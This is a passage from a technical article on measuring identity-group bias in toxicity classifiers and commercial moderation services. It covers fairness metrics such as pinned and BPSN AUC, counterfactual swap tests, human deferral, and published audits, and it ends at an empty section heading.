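Adjusting the scores after training did not solve the problem. Surana tried temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by the same factor, but the best setting for all three models left the scores unchanged. This method can't lower one group's scores alone or move every score in the same direction. Using a separate threshold for each group didn't help the ordinary model much either. The gap in error rates between comments about white people and background comments went from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the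 gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Separate thresholds work best when subgroup AUC is high, and it was only 0.763 for comments about white people.

### Sending uncertain comments to people

A site can avoid some automatic errors by having moderators decide the comments with scores near 0.5, but they won't see a comment that the model wrongly scores at 0.99. In Surana's experiment, when people decided the 30% of comments with scores closest to 0.5, the ordinary model's overall error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap between comments about women and the background almost disappeared, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 percentage points.

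Part of the gap arises because groups differ in the share of their comments that are toxic, which also distorts pinned AUC. Suppose a model misses 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds. Its total error rate is about 5% for a background in which 7% of comments are toxic, but 15% for a group in which 34% are toxic, as in Surana's sample for white people. False positive and false negative rates for each group would show more clearly whether deferral is unfair.

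In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues avoided this difficulty by defining groups by both label and identity. They tested deferral on five datasets, including Civil Comments, where they looked at mentions of Christianity. Average accuracy rose in every dataset as the models deferred more cases to people, but accuracy for the worst group in Civil Comments sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Accuracy for that group was also lower than it would have been if the models had spread the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions evenly across groups.

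Jones and colleagues show mathematically how deferral can make a group worse off. They give each decision a margin, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve with an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 40% of the group's comments. When it keeps only decisions with a confidence of at least 1, its accuracy falls to 32%, because more of its confident decisions are wrong than right. For a group with an average margin of 1, the same rule raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, deferral helps groups on which the model is right at least half the time and harms the others.

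They also found that group-robust training largely solved the problem, whereas Surana found that the error rate rose as the group-robust model deferred more comments. The two studies used different models and groups, but their results may differ mainly because of the training itself. In Surana's version, the background still had 83% of the total weight, which limited how much the method could emphasize the groups it was supposed to help. Surana's result is therefore weak evidence against group-robust training in general.

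Sites also have to decide which comments moderators should see. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared sending the highest-scoring comments with sending those closest to 0.5. They trained models on Wikipedia comments, tested them on Wikipedia and Civil Comments, and assumed that the moderator was always right. The accuracy of the combined system is then

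combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model got wrong

If a model is 92% accurate and moderators review 10% of comments, correcting the 40% of those that the model got wrong, the combined accuracy is 96%. Sending moderators the comments the model was uncertain about consistently gave a better combined AUC than sending them the high-scoring ones, and on Wikipedia comments this choice mattered more than any change to the model.

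Much as in Surana's study, a change to the training had mixed effects when the team used focal loss, which gives less weight to comments the model already classifies well. For the basic model, AUC on Civil Comments rose from 0.780 to 0.801, but a measure of how well the model's uncertainty identified its errors fell from 0.358 to 0.302. That drop alone is not conclusive, because the measure tends to fall when a model makes fewer errors, as this one did. But the average squared difference between scores and labels also worsened, rising from 0.025 to 0.038. The combined system still did better with focal loss, because the improvement in ranking outweighed the loss of calibration.

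Kivlichan and colleagues did not report results by identity, but they warn that models may make confident mistakes about reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech. Reviewing uncertain comments would miss those mistakes, while reviewing the highest-scoring comments would catch them before removal. For sites that remove comments only with a moderator's approval, the researchers suggest sending moderators a mixture of uncertain and high-scoring comments, but they did not test this.

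## Surveys and comparisons of bias metrics for text models

Pinned AUC and its replacements are among many metrics that researchers use to measure bias in text models. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found 26 metrics that compare a model's performance across groups on a practical task. They expressed 22 of these as versions of three general formulas. Two research teams can therefore report different amounts of bias in the same model just because they made different choices within one formula.

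### Three general forms

Each formula needs a scoring function φ, which turns a set of texts into a number or a list of numbers, and a comparison function d, which measures how far apart the results are. For example, φ could be the false positive rate and d the absolute difference. Write S₁ to S_k for the texts about each of k groups, B_i for the background of group i, and N for the number of comparisons:

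- pairwise comparison: (1/N) Σ d(φ(S_i), φ(S_j)), over all pairs of groups
- background comparison: (1/N) Σ d(φ(B_i), φ(S_i)), over all groups
- multi-group comparison: d(φ(S₁), φ(S₂), …, φ(S_k)), with all groups at once

Bias metrics can give different but correct figures for the same model because they measure different things. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% for comments about women, 10% for men and 40% for gay people, and each group has the same number of harmless comments, so the overall rate is 20%. The pairwise differences are 0, 30 and 30 points, an average of 20. The differences from the overall rate are 10, 10 and 20 points, an average of about 13. A multi-group metric that takes the range gives 30 points.

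Dixon and colleagues' equality differences and the average equality gaps (AEGs) are both background comparisons, but the AEGs keep a separate value for each group. BPSN and BNSP AUC do not fit the definition, because a background comparison applies the same φ to the group and the background. The negative AEG meets this requirement because its φ selects the scores of harmless comments in both sets, whereas for BPSN AUC φ would have to select harmless comments about the group but toxic comments from the background. Czarnowska and colleagues note that both AUC metrics would fit if the definition allowed a separate φ for the background.

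Pinned AUC is not among the 26 metrics, although the error-rate sums from the same 2018 paper are. Garg and colleagues' survey of toxic speech detection, published a year later, lists the pinned AUC equality difference alongside subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC.

### Why the metrics disagree

Czarnowska and colleagues then applied the metrics to three models built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. One classified sentences as positive or negative, one added a neutral class, and one identified names of people and places. For each of seven attributes, such as religion and disability, they tested the sentiment models on 60 templates, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences.

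The choice of φ mattered most. For sentences about cisgender people, the two-class model had a clear bias in its false negative rate and none in its false positive rate, because it treated these sentences differently only when they were positive. Checking only false positives would have missed the bias. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a more general study of demographic fairness, found that raising the threshold moved the disparity in false positives towards 0 and the disparity in false negatives towards 1.

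The choice of d, whether a difference or a ratio, can also mislead. The gap between error rates of 0.5% and 1% is smaller than the gap between 40% and 50% when measured as a difference (0.5 versus 10 percentage points), but larger when measured as a ratio (2 versus 1.25). A ratio is hard to interpret without the original rates.

Of the 16 metrics that compare groups of texts, 13 used only the model's final decisions. Metrics based on scores also picked up differences too small to change a decision. The two AEGs were the only metrics tested that showed the direction of a bias, but Czarnowska and colleagues place them halfway between a bias metric and a significance test, since they do not measure the size of a shift. Significance tests have the same drawback. For the three-class model, the differences between nationalities had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, even though nationality was the attribute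 with the least bias.

They recommend using at least one metric based on decisions and one based on scores. All five of Jigsaw's replacement metrics are based on scores, so an auditor following this advice would also measure error rates at the thresholds that sites use.

The experiments show why the metrics disagree, but not which one best predicts harm to users. None of the models was a toxicity classifier. Every group also had the same proportion of positive sentences, so the tests could not show which metrics depend on that proportion, as pinned AUC does.

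Combining the groups' results involves further choices. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, distinguish between aggregating the groups' scores, their gaps from the average and their ratios to it. They also distinguish between averaging across groups and taking the worst one. Two invented models with these BPSN AUCs for four groups illustrate the problem:

- model A: 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.75
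- model B: 0.98, 0.98, 0.78, 0.78

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 | A |
| Lowest AUC | 0.75 | 0.78 | B |
| Average gap from the mean | 0.075 | 0.10 | A |
| Largest gap from the mean | 0.15 | 0.10 | B |

A developer could honestly call either model fairer, so Han and colleagues ask researchers to justify their aggregation method. The first item on their reporting checklist is the number of test examples for each combination of group and label. If papers using pinned AUC reported those counts, readers could see whether differences between groups in the share of toxic examples had distorted the scores.

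### Swapping the identity word

Counterfactual testing, the main alternative to group metrics, changes the identity word in a sentence and measures how much the score moves. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the counterfactual token fairness gap of a sentence x as

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the toxicity score and x′ runs over the versions of x with a different identity word. Their baseline model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, so the gap for this pair is 0.96. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". Averaged over all four swaps, the gap for the sentence about gay people is (0.96 + 0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94) ÷ 4 = 0.78.

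This calculation needs no toxicity labels, and it can reveal a bias that cancels out within a group. Suppose a model scores one harmless sentence 0.8 with "gay" and 0.2 with "straight", and another 0.2 with "gay" and 0.8 with "straight". Both groups have the scores 0.2 and 0.8, so the negative AEG is 0 and their AUCs against any set of toxic comments are the same. But swapping the word changes each sentence's score by 0.6.

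A model can also pass the counterfactual test and fail a group test. If it misses a kind of veiled insult aimed mostly at Muslims, whichever identity word the insult contains, its counterfactual gap is 0 but its BNSP AUC for Muslims is low. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) similarly found in experiments that counterfactual fairness does not always produce equalised odds in image classification.

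Garg, Perot and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the counterfactual gap. They trained neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, ten times for each method, and tested them on comments from another forum. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Logit pairing penalises the model during training for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. The table gives the counterfactual gaps on non-toxic comments of at most ten words or symbols, and the average differences in error rates between identity terms at a threshold of 0.5.

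| Method | Counterfactual gap, words used in training | Counterfactual gap, other words | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing (strong penalty) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blindness and strong logit pairing nearly eliminated the counterfactual gap for the words used in training and halved the false positive gap, but they widened the false negative gap and did little for other identity words. The overall AUC did not reflect these differences, as it was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

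A model can have a gap of zero and still give wrong scores. The blind model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.61, and gave the same score when the last word was "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". A site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the harmless sentence about Jewish people, which the baseline had scored at 0.28. Logit pairing gave the same sentences much better scores of 0.13 or 0.14.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped names instead of identity words. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12.

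They also measured changes in labels at a fixed threshold, using the Jaccard distance between the comments labelled toxic before and after a swap:

distance = 1 − (comments toxic both times ÷ comments toxic at least once)

If 100 comments are labelled toxic before the swap and 100 after it, with 90 in common, the distance is 1 − 90/110 = 0.18. Across thresholds, the average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That is probably a little high, because the distance also counts comments that gain the label, and in the example only 10% of the comments first labelled toxic lost that label.

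### When a swap changes the meaning

Counterfactual tests assume that a text's score should stay the same when a name or identity term is swapped for another, which is not always true. "That's so gay" is a common insult that stops being one when "gay" is replaced with "straight". Comparing someone to Hitler also means something different from comparing them to Gandhi. A model that gives both versions the same score in cases like these is scoring at least one of them incorrectly.

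Swaps that change a comment's proper label account for some of the extra false negatives in the retraining experiment. The model with the strongest logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them would have had a different proper label after a swap, so the other 56 need a different explanation.

Garg, Perot and colleagues concentrated on non-toxic comments because swapping identity words changes the correct label less often there. They acknowledge that some labels still change, since a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power". Some comments also need more than one word changed. The counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", but a single-word swap produces "Jews go to church". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends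 the method to texts with several identity words.

Swap tests are therefore most reliable on short, plainly harmless sentences, and an auditor with labelled data has good reason to calculate group AUCs as well.

### Error-rate gaps and AUC gaps side by side

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to detect toxicity, using part of a set of 400,000 Jigsaw comments with human identity labels. For each model, they measured the gaps between marginalised and other groups in false positive rate, true positive rate and subgroup AUC for gender, race and religion.

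They then built a balanced test set of 55,476 comments by swapping identity words, so that each group within an attribute appeared in the same sentences with the same toxic share. They report that fairness improved on the balanced set. Their figures are more mixed:

| Measure | Gap smaller on balanced set | Gap larger on balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| True positive rate | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
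| Subgroup AUC | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

All three gaps shrank in only two of the nine combinations of model and attribute. For RoBERTa and religion, the AUC gap fell from 0.037 to 0.027 while the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.030 to 0.160. A developer who looked only at AUC would have reported an improvement, even though the share of insults the model caught at its threshold had come to differ much more between religious groups.

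Equal shares of toxic comments cannot explain these changes, because neither the error rates nor subgroup AUC depends on those shares. The more likely cause is that the swaps gave each group the same sentences, which effectively makes the balanced set a counterfactual test. Like other such tests, it can contain wrong labels, because a swapped comment keeps its original label even if the label no longer fits.

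### Bias inside a language model

"Intrinsic" metrics are meant to measure bias in a language model once, before anyone adapts it to detect toxicity. They test, for example, whether the model associates the word for a group with unpleasant words. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues checked whether such results predict bias in use. For 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, they calculated how much each metric varied between groups and then correlated the results across models.

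For bias in detecting toxicity on Jigsaw's data, they used the groups' false positive rates. The correlations with two intrinsic metrics were:

| Intrinsic metric | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between word representations (CEAT) | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| Change in the probability of a word (ILPS) | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

A useful substitute would have correlations close to 1. With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The same ILPS metric had a correlation of 0.73 with racial bias on HateXplain, so success on one dataset did not carry over to another.

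Part of the problem was that the metrics measured different things. CEAT originally used pleasant and unpleasant words. Replacing these with toxic and non-toxic words raised CEAT's correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91. But on Jigsaw's data, the correlations rose only to 0.04 for gender, 0.08 for race and 0.42 for religion.

Even a high correlation would be limited evidence, because a measure of variation does not show which group is worse off. A model could score as biased against Muslims on one metric and against Christians on another, and both metrics would show high variation. Cao and colleagues advise choosing a metric as close as possible to the final use.

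Elsafoury and colleagues found consistent positive correlations between one intrinsic metric, CrowS-Pairs, and all three of their gaps on the balanced set. Another, SEAT, had consistently negative correlations with the gaps. This is weak evidence against the larger study because it covers only three models and three attributes, and a correlation based on three points must exceed 0.997 to be significant.

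### Models that answer only true or false

Many developers now ask a language model whether a comment is toxic and receive a one-word answer, which leaves no range of scores to rank. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 language models using such answers, collected for HELM, a 2023 benchmark. The models date from that period, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Each model had judged 1,000 comments from Civil Comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people. The paper measures bias as the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of the two sets that a model flagged as toxic.

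The gap ranged from 0 to 76 percentage points. Four models had a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a program that never flags anything would get the same figures. Of the other 52 models, 46 had an accuracy below 70.6%.

This matters because Kher and colleagues were studying how to choose a model automatically. Their method scores each model by its accuracy minus the gap multiplied by a weight λ. The most accurate model had 72.2% accuracy and a gap of 9.1 points, and another had 71.2% accuracy and a gap of 2.0. Once λ exceeds about 0.3, the four models that apparently flag nothing score highest, because the second model's score drops to 70.6 (71.2 − 0.3 × 2.0) at that weight.

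The demographic parity gap also ignores differences in toxic share. If q is the toxic share of a group's comments, then

share flagged = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

Suppose that 35% of comments about one group and 24% of comments about another are toxic. A model that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 34.5% of all comments about the first group and 26.8% of those about the second. Raising the false positive rate for the second group from 10% to 20% would nearly close this gap. The model would then score as almost perfectly fair on a metric that compares overall flagging rates, even though it would wrongly flag twice as many comments about the second group as before.

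Kher and colleagues had toxicity labels, so the simplest solution would be to compare error rates, which their method allows. An auditor could also calculate AUCs from the yes-or-no answers, as MLE-bench's grading code does with rounded scores, but these AUCs would add no information beyond the error rates.

Some language models can provide a numerical score. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tests language models as labellers of Civil Comments, including the open model Qwen, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. A comment is flagged if the combined probability of the toxic answers is above one half, or above a threshold set so that the model flags as many comments as the human raters did. The same probabilities could be used to calculate subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC.

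Swap tests also work without scores. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 templates from HateCheck, each filled in with seven groups. For each group, they subtracted the other six groups' average error on a template from the group's own error, then averaged the differences over all templates. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points.

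The gaps in false positives, by contrast, largely disappeared when every group appeared in the same sentences. They came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Anyone comparing error rates on the full benchmark would have attributed these gaps to the identity words instead of to differences in the test sentences.

Wang and Song also examined the models' stated reasons. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its output described the sentence as not targeting a group or as personal dislike, but cited group membership when the same sentence was about another group. Some of these swaps may not be fully equivalent, since "women like you" is a natural way to address one person. However, this does not explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, with sex listed as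 a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap.

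## Audits of commercial moderation services

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run services that score text for hate or abuse. Outsiders cannot inspect the models, but they can submit texts they have already labelled and compare the results with the labels. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) audited all four services this way. It used pinned AUC to compare groups, five years after the metric's inventors published a warning about its limitations.

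The auditors knew of the warning about pinned AUC. They wrote that the measure has "pitfalls" but called it "the best scale-invariant metric to date", meaning the best one that does not depend on a threshold.

### Testing the defence

For this judgement, the audit cites *Nuanced Metrics*, the paper in which Borkan and colleagues proposed the replacements for pinned AUC. Those metrics don't depend on a threshold either, and the audit gives no reason for preferring pinned AUC.

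The audit used Civil Comments, HateXplain and two partly machine-written collections, ToxiGen and MegaSpeech, each with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. This overall balance does not ensure that pinned AUC weights its components equally, which requires each group to have the same toxic share as the background. For example, a dataset can be half toxic overall while 80% of its texts about Muslims and 30% of its texts about women are toxic. The 2024 paper does not report toxic shares by group.

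*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, reports that every dataset was balanced by group as well as overall. Its group sizes add up to 4,268 texts for ToxiGen and 19,228 for Civil Comments, the same totals as in the 2024 audit. The 2024 samples were therefore probably balanced by group too, although readers could not have known this from the 2024 paper.

The unbalanced data from the 2025 audit's word-swap test show how much balancing could have mattered. In that test, 97% of the real sentences about Muslims and 63% of those about Asians were hateful. Against a half-toxic background, BPSN AUC would have a weight of 2% in pinned AUC for Muslims and 19% for Asians, compared with 25% for both if the groups were balanced. A service with a BPSN AUC of 0.60 for each group and 1 for the other components would have a pinned AUC of 0.99 for Muslims and 0.92 for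 Asians.

Pinned AUC does not show the direction of a bias, even when it is computed on balanced data. The 2024 audit concludes that all four services flag too much text about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and that most miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. The only results it publishes for individual groups are pinned AUCs and results from word-swap tests. The word-swap tests support the finding about LGBTQ+ people, but the pinned AUCs do not support any of these claims.

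The 2024 AUCs may reflect only a single threshold for each service. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of non-toxic texts and missed 8.1% of toxic ones. An AUC calculated from those yes-or-no flags would be (1 + 0.919 − 0.075) ÷ 2 = 0.922, which is the AUC the paper reports. The same calculation reproduces 14 of its 16 overall AUCs. The 2025 audit lists the 2024 AUCs for ToxiGen and Civil Comments as accuracy, next to AUCs that are mostly higher (0.974 for Amazon on Civil Comments). If the 2024 group results were also calculated from flags, they don't measure performance across thresholds, which is the reason for using an AUC.

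### Five services and eight groups

The 2025 audit added Perspective and sent more than five million queries. It replaced MegaSpeech with the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of real posts that often express prejudice indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues again compared groups using pinned AUC, which they again called the most reliable threshold-free metric. They also examined each group's false positive and false negative rates, which, unlike pinned AUC, show the direction of bias.

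The overall error rates differ greatly between ordinary comments and ToxiGen, where much of the hate contains no slurs:

| Service | Non-toxic texts flagged, Civil Comments | Toxic texts missed, Civil Comments | Non-toxic texts flagged, ToxiGen | Toxic texts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
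| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The error rates reported for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxiGen are doubtful. On balanced data they would give an accuracy of 81%, but the paper reports 70%. The 2024 audit found a miss rate of 56%, which is more consistent with the 70% accuracy.

The good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well some services perform. Jigsaw published that dataset and built Perspective, and the 2024 audit raised the suspicion that Amazon had trained on it. Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments but only 0.739 on SBIC.

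The pinned AUCs by group on Civil Comments were:

| Service | Asian | Black | Disabled | Women | Jewish | Latinx | LGBTQIA+ | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
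| Perspective | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

LGBTQIA+ people have the lowest value for three of the five services. According to the audit's summary, the services were most accurate for women, followed by Black people, but here Black people have the lowest or second-lowest value for every service except Google's. Some differences could also be due to chance. Only 130 of the texts mention Latinx people, so OpenAI's 0.87 for that group has a margin of error of about 0.04.

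Amazon's average of 0.85 for LGBTQIA+ people does not show which of the component AUCs are low. If the service's overall AUC of 0.974 is a fair estimate of its background AUC, the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs must average about 0.81. All three could be mediocre, or one could be very poor.

The error rates are more informative. The audit found that the services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. They often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service in particular missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. Google's service was the most extreme case. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were toxic. The false positive rate reached 99% on texts about Jewish and disabled people.

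Google's results may stem from the auditors' choice of categories rather than prejudice in the model. Each service returns scores for several categories, and the auditors took the highest score among those they judged relevant. The Google categories they list include "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons", which are topics rather than kinds of abuse. If the comparison included them, a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability would score high because of its subject. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives include "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax", which fits this explanation. The 2024 paper reports that the excess flagging persisted with other choices of categories, though the auditors could not entirely rule out a mistake on their part.

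The auditors also read a sample of the errors. Between 19% and 28% of each service's misses were implicit hate. Neutral mentions of a group caused 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of those from Perspective, whose developer, Jigsaw, had worked on this problem. But the auditors thought 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, so some of the measured error came from the labels.

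### What the word swaps found

For the counterfactual test, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real posts. They subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's, so a negative result means the marginalised version scored higher.

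LGBTQIA+ words had the most negative results overall, across every service and both sets of sentences. The average was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+", so a single figure for the whole group would hide much of the problem. Amazon's service showed the largest bias, against Muslims and Jews, but not in hateful sentences, where other words had already raised the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

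Words for Latinx people usually scored lower than the "white" alternatives, and the bias against Black people appeared small, but both results depend on the comparison word. Averaged across services, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, "Being Black is fun" 0.31 and "Being Female is fun" 0.16. Compared with the sentence about white people, the one about Black people counts as slightly favoured, although it scored almost twice as high as the one about women. Comparing each group with the average of all groups would have avoided relying on a single comparison word.

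Google's service showed no large bias against Muslims in the swaps, which surprised the auditors because it had produced many false positives. A religion category that inflated the scores could explain this result, since "Christian" would also raise that category's score.

### Advice on thresholds

Perspective missed 75% of the toxic sentences in ToxiGen, yet its AUC on the dataset was 0.829. It generally scored toxic sentences higher than harmless ones, but most of the toxic sentences still scored below the threshold. Since it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences, a lower threshold would probably have caught far more hate with a modest increase in false positives. AUC was higher than accuracy in most of the audit's comparisons, and the auditors suggest that badly chosen thresholds may explain part of the error.

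The auditors want providers to publish tutorials, thresholds for specific uses, and warnings about known weaknesses, for example that a model trained mainly on explicit hate may miss implicit hate. Of the five providers, only Jigsaw gave substantial guidance on thresholds. OpenAI told customers to choose them carefully, and Google left testing to customers and disclaimed responsibility for how they used the scores. The auditors also oppose fully automatic removal without safeguards and warn that human moderators may defer too readily to a score.

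This is sensible advice, but a published threshold should come with error rates for each group at that threshold.

### When the cut-off depends on the group

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found that the same score sometimes leads to different decisions depending on which group a text mentions, although choosing a threshold assumes that it does not. They tested Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the same check would work on current models.

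Their test sentences combined 125 groups with the same hateful phrases, such as "All [group] are criminals", giving 7,668 sentences per group. The four language models had to rate each sentence from 1 to 10 and also say whether it needed flagging. For each model and group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

probability of a flag = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The decision boundary is the score at which this probability reaches one half, which is −a ÷ b. The boundary varied by group for all four language models. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Mistral Large's boundary was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and 0.5 for sentences about Asians. The two dedicated moderation services used fixed cut-offs, which appeared to be 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral.

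Some of the estimates deserve caution. The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 is only about one point on the ten-point scale. Claude's boundary for the most severe anti-Black slur was effectively zero, but its average score for those sentences was the maximum, so there were hardly any lower scores from which to estimate the boundary. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences containing slurs, so its boundaries for those terms are also uncertain.

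A ranking measure can miss this kind of bias completely. Suppose a model scores every sentence about Christians exactly as it scores the same sentence about Asians, but flags the first group above 0.4 and the second above 0.5. Pinned AUC, subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are then the same for both groups, and both average equality gaps are zero. Yet a harmless sentence scored 0.45 is flagged only if it is about Christians. The unequal treatment comes from the thresholds, which are applied after scoring and do not affect any of these metrics.

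The model's own decision boundary matters only if a site acts on the model's yes-or-no answers, in which case an auditor has to compare error rates based on those answers. If the site applies its own threshold to the scores, the boundary has no effect. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to audit language models with far fewer queries, but it too was designed for ranking metrics that ignore thresholds.

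A fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because scores can differ between groups. OpenAI's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when they were about "woke people". Mistral's service gave those about "woke people" an average of 0.943. Some of this variation reflects different definitions of hate speech, many of which protect religion but not political opinion. Mistral's service also gave positive sentences about white nationalists scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.02. These Mistral scores are harder to justify, unless praise for such a group counts as hateful in itself.

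### What outsiders can and cannot establish

An outside audit shows how a service responded to chosen texts on particular dates, which is enough to prove that a fault exists. If a service scores a harmless sentence higher when it contains "gay" than when it contains "straight" in the same place, the auditor's lack of internal access does not invalidate the result.

It is harder to establish how often the fault harms anyone, partly because customers choose their own thresholds and may have people review the results. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested a finished product, the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, in private channels where they chose the settings and recorded which messages got through. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages and blocked up to 89.5% of harmless ones that used sensitive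 words to educate or encourage. The study does not show which settings streamers choose in practice.

Real traffic also differs from test data. In the balanced Civil Comments sample, about 63% of the texts that Google's service flagged were toxic. With the same error rates and the dataset's original toxic share of 8%, only about 13% of flagged texts would be toxic. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a disparity between groups can also look larger or smaller than it is if the test queries don't represent the texts a model receives in use. The paper suggests that auditors with different sets of queries pool their summary statistics.

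Providers can also change a model without telling anyone. The 2025 audit's main tests were run in March and April 2024 and again in June and July. The results were consistent, but they don't show how later versions perform. In their 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a newer version of Perspective. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so nobody can be sure of repeating Fasching and Lelkes's test on the same model. Google's practice has improved. According to Google Cloud's *Version history*, customers using one of its software libraries have been able to specify a model version since July 2024.

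Undocumented limits can also distort an audit. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. In the 2025 audit, Civil Comments texts about Black people averaged 74 words, so many probably exceeded the limit. The audit would count an insult near the end of a long comment as a miss, even though the model had never processed it.

### Perspective at the end of 2026

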